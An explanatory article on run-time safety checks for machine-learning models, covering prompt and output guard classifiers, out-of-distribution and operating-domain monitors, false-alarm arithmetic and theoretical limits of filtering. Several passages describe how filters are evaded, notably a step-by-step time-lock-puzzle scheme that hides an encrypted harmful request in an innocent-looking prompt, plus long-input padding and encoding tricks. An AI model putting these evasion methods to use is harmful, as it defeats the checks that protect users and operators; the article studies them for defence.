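# Output guardrails and external failure detection: what each check sees, what it misses and how they are combined

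## Where a check can sit and what it can decide

A run-time check examines what a machine-learning model receives, computes or produces while in use, and can stop or change the result. It can refuse a request to a chatbot or withhold the reply, or trigger a safer manoeuvre in a car or drone when the vision software looks unreliable. Engineers add these checks because testing before release misses some failures. A neural network learns its task from examples, so nobody has written down exactly which conditions it works in, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of checks on machine vision, gives both as reasons why offline safety measures often fall short.

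People who build physical systems usually call such a component a safety monitor, which observes a model at run time and triggers a response when it classifies something as unsafe. People who build on language models usually call it a guardrail, which enforces a policy on a model's inputs or outputs at run time. Both terms cover components that do very different jobs.

### The path of a request

For example, an online shop might run its assistant on a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. This message is input, and so are the shop's returns terms if its software fetches them and adds them to the text the model receives. The model turns the text into activations, the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers, and uses them to produce a reply, the output. If the assistant can use tools,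 part of the output is a command to the payment system, and the refund is an effect in the world.

A check can run at several points on the path from request to reply. *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, lists input rails that act before the model runs, retrieval rails on fetched documents, dialog rails that steer a conversation over several turns, execution rails on tool calls and their results, and output rails on the reply. Input and output rails are the most common. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, divides the path by decision instead: whether to admit the request, where to route it, what evidence to fetch, and whether to release the answer.

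Where a check sits limits what it can detect. An input check can avoid running the model at all, but it cannot examine an answer that does not exist yet. An output check can read the answer but cannot see how the model arrived at it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a prompt filter and a response filter as the usual production layout. It objects that neither filter can see the model's internal processing, and that an attack has already succeeded by the time the response filter reads the reply. The objection about timing seems too strong for plain text, since the filter can still withhold a reply that no customer has received, but it holds for an assistant that issued a refund halfway through its answer. Reading activations would give a check a view of the internal processing, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model over the internet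 typically lacks.

Tool calls should have their own check because some of their effects are permanent. The shop can correct a wrong sentence in its next message, but it may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes guardrails for tool-using agents as monitors that look at each action the agent proposes. Before the action runs, the monitor can stop it, change it or refer it to someone else for a decision.

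In a self-driving car, the input is a camera image, the output might be a box labelled "pedestrian", and the effect is braking. The car may also carry a laser scanner, which measures distances independently of the vision model. The shop's order database and returns terms similarly provide evidence that doesn't come from the model. An external checker compares the model's output with such evidence, so what it can establish depends on the evidence as much as on the output.

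### Forbidden content and wrong results

If the customer asks where a neighbour who bought the same kettle lives and the assistant gives the right address, the answer is correct but breaks the shop's privacy policy. The assistant might also tell a customer who asks about the returns period that it is 60 days when the terms say 30. That answer is false, even though it is polite, on topic and within every rule about content.

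A filter that looks for personal data stops the address but lets the 60-day claim through. A checker that looks up each claim in the shop's records stops the 60-day claim but passes the address, because the records confirm it. Making the checker more accurate would only make it pass the address more reliably.

The designer of a check chooses what it reads and what it tests for, and almost any combination is possible.

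| What the check reads | A test for forbidden content | A test for a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Classifier for jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's training | Detector of inputs unlike the training data |
| Activations | Classifier for harmful intent | Classifier for hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis |
| Output | Classifier for violence, self-harm or personal data | Test for objects that flicker in and out of successive video frames |
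| Proposed action | Rule against payments to unknown accounts | Test that the refund equals the price paid |
| Evidence from elsewhere | List of people who may receive an address | Returns terms, or a second sensor |

Products tend to mix the two columns. NVIDIA lists response filtering and fact checking side by side as uses of output rails. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a software library, offers both moderation and hallucination detection. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that reads activations and checks query intent, response safety and hallucination through a single interface. A buyer can learn from the label "output guardrails" where a product's checks read, but still has to ask what they test for.

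The formal definitions leave the same gap. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats a guardrail as a filter after generation that maps each output to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Whoever writes the policy decides whether 0 means "forbidden" or "false".

A related distinction comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) separated policy detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, from anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still produce errors, and they argue for judging a monitor by the incorrect predictions it catches.

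### Inside the model or beside it

Ferreira and colleagues sort detection mechanisms by how they fit into the system. Internal mechanisms are part of the model, which its developers train to return an answer with an indication of how far to trust it. One family replaces the single answer with a probability distribution over possible answers. Another builds knowledge of the task into the network, such as how categories relate to each other, so that incoherent predictions can be detected. A third trains the model to reject an input, giving no prediction, when it is too uncertain.

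External mechanisms are components separate from the model. The survey groups them by whether they read the model's inputs, its internal representations, its outputs or data from other sensors. A separate safety team can build one after the model is finished and change it without altering the model. Changing a built-in rejection mechanism means retraining the whole model, but training the two together can improve performance on a specific task. The survey finds the published results too conflicting to rank the methods.

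"External" in this scheme describes who built the check and how, so an external check can still read the model's internals. A small classifier that reads activations counts as external if its makers trained it separately. The shop's filter for personal data is external too. Ferreira and colleagues wrote about perception, where no correct label is forbidden, but their classification also applies to output filters, which it counts as external monitors. The terms "output guardrail" and "external failure detector" can therefore overlap. Guardrails usually look for forbidden output and failure detectors for wrong output. The evidence often differs too, since a failure detector may use something the model did not produce.

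Other papers use "intrinsic" and "external" differently, sometimes in the opposite sense. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, class moderation filters as external safeguards, as the survey does. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) counts learned classifiers on inputs and outputs as intrinsic, and reserves "external" for controls that limit what an agent is able to do, regardless of what the model is disposed to do. *SingProbe* uses "intrinsic" for checks on activations, because they run inside the generation process. Each usage is consistent, but a claim such as "external guardrails are safer" is unclear unless "external" is defined.

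### Two vocabularies

The vocabulary of monitors comes from dependability engineering, the study of how to build systems that people can justifiably rely on. Two professional groups in fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and the work it began led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present.

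In the shop, the fault is whatever led the model to produce 60, perhaps a pattern learned from other shops' terms in its training data. The error is the number in the unsent reply. The failure occurs when the customer receives it, and a check between error and failure is a form of fault tolerance. The leaked address is also a failure if the shop's specification forbids disclosing addresses, so dependability engineers have one word for both bad replies. Most research on monitoring machine-learning models has addressed the narrower task of detecting when a model is wrong. The checking components have had many names, including safety kernels, checkers, guardian agents and safety bags.

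Guardrails for language models have a different origin, in content moderation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which presents a safeguard model from Meta, describes the tools that websites use to moderate posts as a natural starting point and explains why they fall short. None of those tools distinguished the risk a user poses from the risk an assistant poses, and each enforced a fixed policy. The Meta team instead trained a language model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with written guidelines for six risk categories such as criminal planning and self-harm. The model classifies prompts and responses as separate tasks. The paper keeps the vocabulary of moderation, including "taxonomy", "guideline", "policy" and "violation". None of the six categories covers falsehood, so the 60-day reply is "safe" under all of them.

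Ramnauth and colleagues find that research on guardrails for these models has developed largely in isolation from robotics and has often rediscovered ideas that engineers of autonomous systems formalised decades ago. Shared terms can also cause confusion. In machine learning theory, an "error" is a distance between functions, such as that between the function a model has learned and the best one it could have learned. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, uses footnotes to mark where "error" has this sense rather than its meaning in dependability engineering.

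The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether the idea of guardrails oversimplifies how to control the risks of AI, and turns to safety engineering for more detailed strategies. A roadside barrier works because someone has already found the dangerous bend. Safety engineers likewise analyze the hazards first and derive the checks from that analysis. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory, where the analysis produces a plain-language objective that the robot must not collide with a human. Engineers then turn this into a condition a monitor can test, which is that the braking distance must stay below the distance to any obstacle the laser senses.

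This translation becomes difficult with learned perception. An emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. A laser alone cannot distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car useless. Camera pixels can distinguish them only with a model to interpret the image, so the monitor has to check the learned pedestrian detector itself.

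Applying the same exercise to the shop gives a more useful list than "add guardrails" does. To catch the disclosure of an address, a check must compare the reply with what this customer is allowed to know. To catch a false returns period, it must compare the reply with the terms, and to prevent a refund to the wrong account, it must examine the payment command before it runs.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

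Most learned checks compute a score and flag a case when the score reaches a threshold. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe". The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it rejects. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

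Neither rate can be measured until someone defines what counts as bad. Ferreira and colleagues note that researchers can get a different evaluation of the same detector on the same test set by relabeling the cases from "unusual input" to "wrong prediction". The shop's personal-data filter may miss very few addresses but nearly all false statements.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a guard can have no misses and no false alarms in an idealised case. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the output and returns "block" or "pass". If the model can produce every finite string, a perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can itself serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists,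 an algorithm can decide whether a given string is forbidden by searching through the model's prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, then running the guard on that prompt and output and returning its verdict.

A list of banned phrasings passes this test, but a general requirement that outputs be true fails it, as does a ban on any text that would do harm when a computer runs it. For policies like the last two, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, even if the guard is itself a language model.

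Forbidden content can be harder to detect than a wrong result. A ban defined by consequences is as undecidable as truth, while comparing a refund with the price on an order takes one line of code. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a named set of actions if it sees each step a program takes and can stop any step before it happens. Their theorem concerns the number of strings and sets no lower bound on a guard's average error in ordinary use. They therefore recommend replacing "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

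### When bad cases are rare

A check with very good detection and false-alarm rates can still produce mostly false flags. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. A check catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags are correct.

That share is the precision of the check. With *p* for the share of cases that are bad, *c* for the share of bad cases caught and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

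precision = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is small, the false-alarm term dominates. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, using the example of a computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

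The same arithmetic applies to a check on correctness. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot faulty references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. When bad cases are more common, false alarms make up a smaller share of flags, but the problem remains. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the malicious share of real queries to language models at roughly 8%, and in its worked example 44% of the flagged queries are malicious.

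The effect often doesn't show in published evaluations, because their test sets contain a far larger share of bad cases than real traffic is likely to. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors meant to catch agents taken over by an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied that share. They also tested a simple detector of their own, which scored a random attacked session higher than a random ordinary one about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, its precision would be about 80% on a test set split evenly between attacks and ordinary sessions.

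How much a precision of 9% matters depends on what a flag triggers. If the assistant only declines to answer, about 1,000 people in a million get an undeserved refusal, and the number of harmful exchanges that get through drops from 100 to 5. Many operators would accept that. But an operator that suspended a customer's account after each flag would suspend more than ten innocent people for every guilty one.

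## Checks on the input before the model runs

An input-side detector examines data before it reaches a model and decides whether the model should run on it. In cars and aircraft, the detector usually compares sensor readings with conditions the engineers planned for, or with the data the model learned from. For a language model, the detector is usually a classifier that reads the user's request.

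### Rules on operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is the set of stated conditions under which it should work. The term comes from self-driving cars, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. An ODD monitor turns these conditions into rules and checks live readings against them.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, work through the case of a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, which six ranges define:

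| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

A satellite receiver can supply the aircraft's position, and inertial sensors can supply its three rotation angles. If the aircraft rolls to 12°, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it, even if the image is clear. Similar rules could reject images when visibility is below a minimum or the camera reports a fault.

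Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify and certify the monitor, which is much harder to do for a neural network. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues develop such monitors for future air taxis. Flight tests in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) indicated that the monitors can support performance as well as safety.

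The rules cover only conditions that someone has specified and an instrument measures. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built tests only the six ranges, because their image collection has no weather data. Fog in an image does not change the position or angles, so this monitor cannot detect it.

The conditions are also difficult to write down. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. Even when the specification is clear, the training data may not match it. Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the approach cone and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They discarded the rest before training.

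### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the model learned from. An OOD detector builds a description of the training data and rejects inputs that differ from it, so nobody has to list the acceptable conditions. It rejects them because neural networks tend to perform well on data similar to their training data and worse on other data.

A simple version uses image statistics. Following Torens and colleagues, Dario and colleagues compute the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and edge content of every training image. They fit a curve to the distribution of each measure and set its accepted range by cutting off the extremes at a chosen quantile, for example 1%. At run time the detector computes the same four measures for the new image and flags it if any falls outside its range.

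The choice of quantile causes some false alarms. If each of the four ranges leaves out 1% of the training images, together they leave out between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the excluded images overlap. The detector will also reject about that share of ordinary images.

Ferreira and colleagues find that methods of this kind are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather. Engineers have used them to find water droplets in driving images, for example. The methods do poorly when the content changes but the general appearance does not. A photograph of an overturned truck can be as bright and as full of edges as one of an upright truck.

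An autoencoder can pick up more of the content. It consists of an encoder *E*, which compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, and a decoder *D*, which rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train the two together on ordinary images until the copies closely resemble the originals. The short list has no room for every detail, so the autoencoder comes to rely on regularities in those images and tends to rebuild other kinds of image badly. The detector measures how badly:

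reconstruction error = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖²

An autoencoder check rejects an image when the reconstruction error exceeds a preset threshold. Another version looks for outliers among the autoencoder's compressed representations instead. Researchers have used autoencoders in simulated driving to anticipate misbehaviour after a change in the weather. But an autoencoder is a second neural network, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore accurately rebuild an image that the driving model misreads.

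A detector that directly estimates how probable each input is and rejects the improbable ones can fail even when its estimates are perfect, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In their example, ordinary inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and abnormal inputs come from the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability, so the detector has to reject both or accept both. Yet −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the ordinary curve as from the abnormal one, while 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the abnormal one.

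To separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, the detector needs some information about what the abnormal ones look like, and its designers rarely have that in advance. The problem also appeared when Li and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at flagging pictures from a general collection as abnormal.

### Prompt classifiers

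A harmful request to a chatbot can be written in ordinary English, so a detector of unusual text would often miss it. Prompt classifiers instead learn from labelled examples to detect requests that are harmful in themselves, jailbreaks, and injected instructions, which an attacker plants in a document or web page that the model will read.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report led by the company Astroware AI, describes a current example of a prompt classifier. Astroware AI released the classifier in July 2026 with downloadable weights, in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both are small language models that read a prompt and generate a label naming a verdict and a policy area. The software reduces the label to "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator decides whether to block the request, send it to a larger classifier or have a person review it.

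Language models wrote the training prompts from a written policy, a method that Anthropic introduced for its own classifiers. The policy has 29 harmful and 17 harmless areas, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests.

The large middle group is meant to stop the classifier from relying on keywords. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, "accelerant" and "pour pattern" can appear both in a request for help with arson and in a question about investigating it. The developers also apply role-play framings and encodings such as Base64 to both harmful and harmless prompts. The classifier can also learn to rely on a prompt's language. When an early design translated only the harmful prompts, the classifier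 flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

On seven public English test sets, the 0.8B version averages an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100, and the 4B version averages 92.1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. The best competing open classifier, with 7 billion parameters, averages 87.0, but some competitors beat both versions on two of the seven sets.

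The 0.8B version wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. For the 4B version, one table in the paper gives these rates as 3.5% and 9.6%, while another gives 4.7% and 7.7%, so it is unclear whether the larger version mainly reduces false alarms or misses.

The developers reviewed 1,420 failures and concluded that 77% of the misses were harmless prompts that the test sets had mislabelled as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting these labels lowers the 0.8B version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers attributed only 3% of the false alarms to labelling mistakes. Some of the relabelled examples are convincing, but the procedure favours the classifier. The reviewers applied the policy it had learned and re-examined only its disagreements with the test labels, so they could not find cases where the classifier and the label were both wrong.

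A false-alarm rate of 4.3% is high for a check that runs on every request. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, it would produce about 43,000 false flags and about 90 correct ones. Real traffic probably contains fewer borderline requests than the test sets, so the rate in use should be lower. But the rate would have to fall by a factor of several hundred before half the flags were correct.

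The errors are much more frequent in some languages:

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
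| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates in its text with 4.3% on the English test sets, but its table gives 22.1% for English. If the table is right, every other group has more misses than English, but only the Indic and Southeast Asian languages have far more false alarms. The 0.8B version rejects about two thirds of safe prompts in those languages. The developers attribute this to the small share of harmful training examples in those languages. Their own data make that doubtful, because the share is higher for the Indic group (28.7%) than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where false alarms are a third as common.

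Long inputs are another difficulty because the classifier was trained on prompts of at most 1,200 tokens (word fragments), and an attacker can put a harmful request after pages of filler. The developers therefore cut the text into overlapping windows, classify each one, and flag the whole input if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a 10,000-token document takes about four passes, and each pass adds a chance of a false alarm. If every window of a harmless document had a 4.3% chance of a false flag, the chance for the whole document could reach 17%.

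The classifier reads the user's prompt before retrieved documents or tool results arrive, so it misses any instructions injected in them. To catch these, an operator needs another check when the document or result enters the model's context.

### Deciding without the model

None of the three kinds of check needs access to the model's weights or activations, so they also work with a model that the operator only rents. An OOD detector, however, needs the training data or something close to it, which an operator who rents a model rarely has.

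Because the check is independent of the model, its verdict is the same whichever model receives the request. If an operator replaced the model with a less safe one, the prompt classifier would pass and block exactly the same requests. It blocks suspicious requests that the model would have answered harmlessly, which a filter that reads the answer could let through. It also passes innocent-looking requests that lead this particular model to a harmful answer.

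In perception, too, an image can be valid at the pixel level and produce a confident answer even though the internal features that the answer should depend on are missing. EASA's guidance lists the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal picture of the scene, as things to monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that there is still no established monitor for the situation representation.

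Ferreira and colleagues conclude that input monitoring works well when the operational design domain is clear and the model is reliably free of errors inside it. They also describe a partial remedy, in which the detector learns from the system's past failures. One group trained a detector to predict a self-driving car's disengagements, using sequences of camera images and other car data from the lead-up to earlier disengagements. Such a detector still bases its decision on the input, but its training data include information about where this particular system fails.

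### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch wrong answers, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. They call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the monitored model gets it wrong. Another model trained on the same data would have a different scope, but the same inputs would be OOD. Because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, even a good OOD detector rejects some correct results and misses some errors.

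The boundary of "unfamiliar" is also vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of a standard image collection in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear from these figures at which step the photographs became OOD. It is usually easier to establish whether an answer is right, because researchers can compare the model's answers with the labels on the test images.

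In their main experiment, the researchers measured how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They took three image collections as the familiar data and paired each with nine sets of OOD images. Three of the nine contained objects from categories the model had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. This gave 27 OOD datasets, and testing each with two network designs gave 54 test cases. No real detector is perfect, so the researchers used their knowledge of which images were OOD to simulate one that rejected all of those and accepted everything else.

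In tests with unfamiliar categories, this ideal detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. The errors it missed were on familiar images. These tests should be the easiest for it, since every answer about an unknown category is wrong and the detector is right to reject it. On altered and adversarial images, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

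The brightness figures show that unfamiliarity is a worse proxy for error when the change to the input is milder. On 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened to the third level, where accuracy is 55.2%, the model makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the brightened ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects all the brightened photographs, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, and discards 552 correct answers. At the milder second level, it catches only 196 of 259 errors, or 76%, and discards 804 correct answers.

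The same researchers compared six existing monitors, all of which read the model's internal features or output scores. The monitors ranked differently on recognising OOD images than on catching errors. The one that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of OOD images. A buyer who chose by published OOD scores could therefore pick a monitor that catches fewer errors than another would.

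There is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Test images can show how often a model is right under the conditions they cover, but a correct answer under other conditions gives little assurance that the next one will be correct. Dario and colleagues, a team that includes Guérin, call rejecting such inputs a precautionary principle, and they accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because these are rare. Their runway system runs ODD and OOD checks before the network and an error detector after it. Guérin's results seem to me to count against using an OOD detector alone, or judging it by OOD scores, more than against using one at all.

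### Prompts that no cheap filter can recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no prompt filter that takes much less compute to run than the model can catch every harmful request. This result depends on the filter having limited time, whereas the theorem about undecidable policies described earlier applies even to algorithms with unlimited time.

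The theorem on prompt filters assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, although the filter's makers may query the model while training the filter. It also assumes that the filter accepts ordinary, innocent prompts with high probability and that these prompts vary greatly. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create, but nobody can solve one without a set amount of computation, even with many computers in parallel.

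The puzzle in the proof asks for the value of

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way is to square *r* and take the remainder, *t* times in a row. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, an outsider needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and computes 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the outsider's route takes as long as the creator wishes.

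An attacker uses the puzzle as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution as the key. Puzzle and encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker hides these bits in an innocent prompt. A program that generates text picks each word with the help of random numbers, and the attacker feeds it the bits instead. If two next words are equally likely, for example, one bit chooses between them. The result reads like any other prompt from that program.
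3. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Since the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, it must either pass both or reject both. Two other theorems cover filters that can run much longer than the model, within the usual limits of efficient computation, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem extends the argument to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

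Ball and colleagues prove a different kind of result for output filters. They assume that an outside standard determines how harmful an output is, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They then show that for every model there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some such standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. In the proof, the harm comes from a message locked inside a puzzle in the text. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to judge. They have in mind cases such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the harm may appear only once somebody carries out the plan.

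These theorems prove that certain models exist. The paper concedes that the model in the first theorem may behave in a contrived way, since it has to decode hidden bits and obey them, but argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Its example is the theft of more than 60 million dollars from an Ethereum contract in 2016. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than the theorems, which do not show that every model has such a hole. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) keep the main condition, stating that input filtering alone fails if the filter uses substantially less computation than the model. The paper's conference version has the milder title *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

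In an ordinary product, a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters may guard a far more capable model. A user can then get past the classifier with any code or cipher that the larger model can read and the classifier cannot. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training a classifier on common encodings without trying to teach it to decode arbitrary ones.

The theorem leaves several defences open. An operator can spend as much computation on the filter as on the model, though the authors ask why anyone would then still need the untrusted model. The theorem does not cover a check that reads the model's activations, because that check has access to the internals. It also does not cover an application that accepts only a few fixed commands, which leave no room for a hidden message. In the attack on prompt filters, the model eventually answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter can still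 stop the answer if its harm is easy to recognise.

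## Filters on the model's output

An output filter checks the model's text and releases, changes or blocks it. It acts only after the model has started writing, and by then a user in a chat window may already be reading the output.

### From a reply to a decision

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant where a neighbour lives, and the assistant writes a reply with the neighbour's name and street. The filter receives the reply, usually together with the customer's message, and checks it against a policy that lists the forbidden categories. Its classifier might score the reply 0.91 for personal data, 0.02 for violence and 0.01 for self-harm. If the shop has set the threshold for personal data at 0.80, the software sends a standard refusal instead of the reply.

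The shop could set a lower threshold for self-harm, where a miss is more serious. Many guard models return only one overall "unsafe" score, so the operator cannot set thresholds by category. The classifier can be anything from a list of patterns to a large general model, and the choice affects accuracy, delay and how easily the shop can change its policy.

### Fixed rules

A pattern can find every 16-digit number that passes the checksum for payment cards, or every string shaped like an email address. A format rule can confirm that a reply meant for another program has the fields that program requires. Such rules take almost no time to run and always give the same result for the same text, so engineers can test them thoroughly. When a rule finds personal data, the software can often delete just those characters and release the rest. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, a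 vendor's comparison, lists personal data as content to redact and forbidden content as content to block.

Rules fail when the same meaning can take many forms. A pattern for street addresses catches "14 Mill Lane" but misses "the blue house opposite the post office". *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that checks customer-facing assistants at Uber. It reports that fixed rules are hard to maintain across many different assistants and often miss violations that depend on context.

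### Trained guard models

A guard model is a language model trained on labelled prompts or replies. Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early example. Two of its successors, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, caught only 54% and 53% of harmful replies in tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026).

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares current open guards on six English sets of labelled replies. The paper's own guard checks outputs as a companion to the prompt classifier HaloGuard 1.0 and uses the same written policy. The scores below are F1 out of 100. HarmBench contains replies to harmful requests, XSTest-Response contains mostly safe replies to requests that sound harmful, and WildGuardTest contains many replies to adversarial prompts.

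| Guard | Parameters | Average of six sets | HarmBench | XSTest-Response | WildGuardTest | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 96.4 | 85.4 | 71.9 | at every token |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 83.6 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 79.5 | after the reply |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | after the reply |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 81.0 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 | at every token |
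| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 80.7 | after the reply |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 billion | 80.2 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 77.6 | after the reply |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 66.4 | after the reply |

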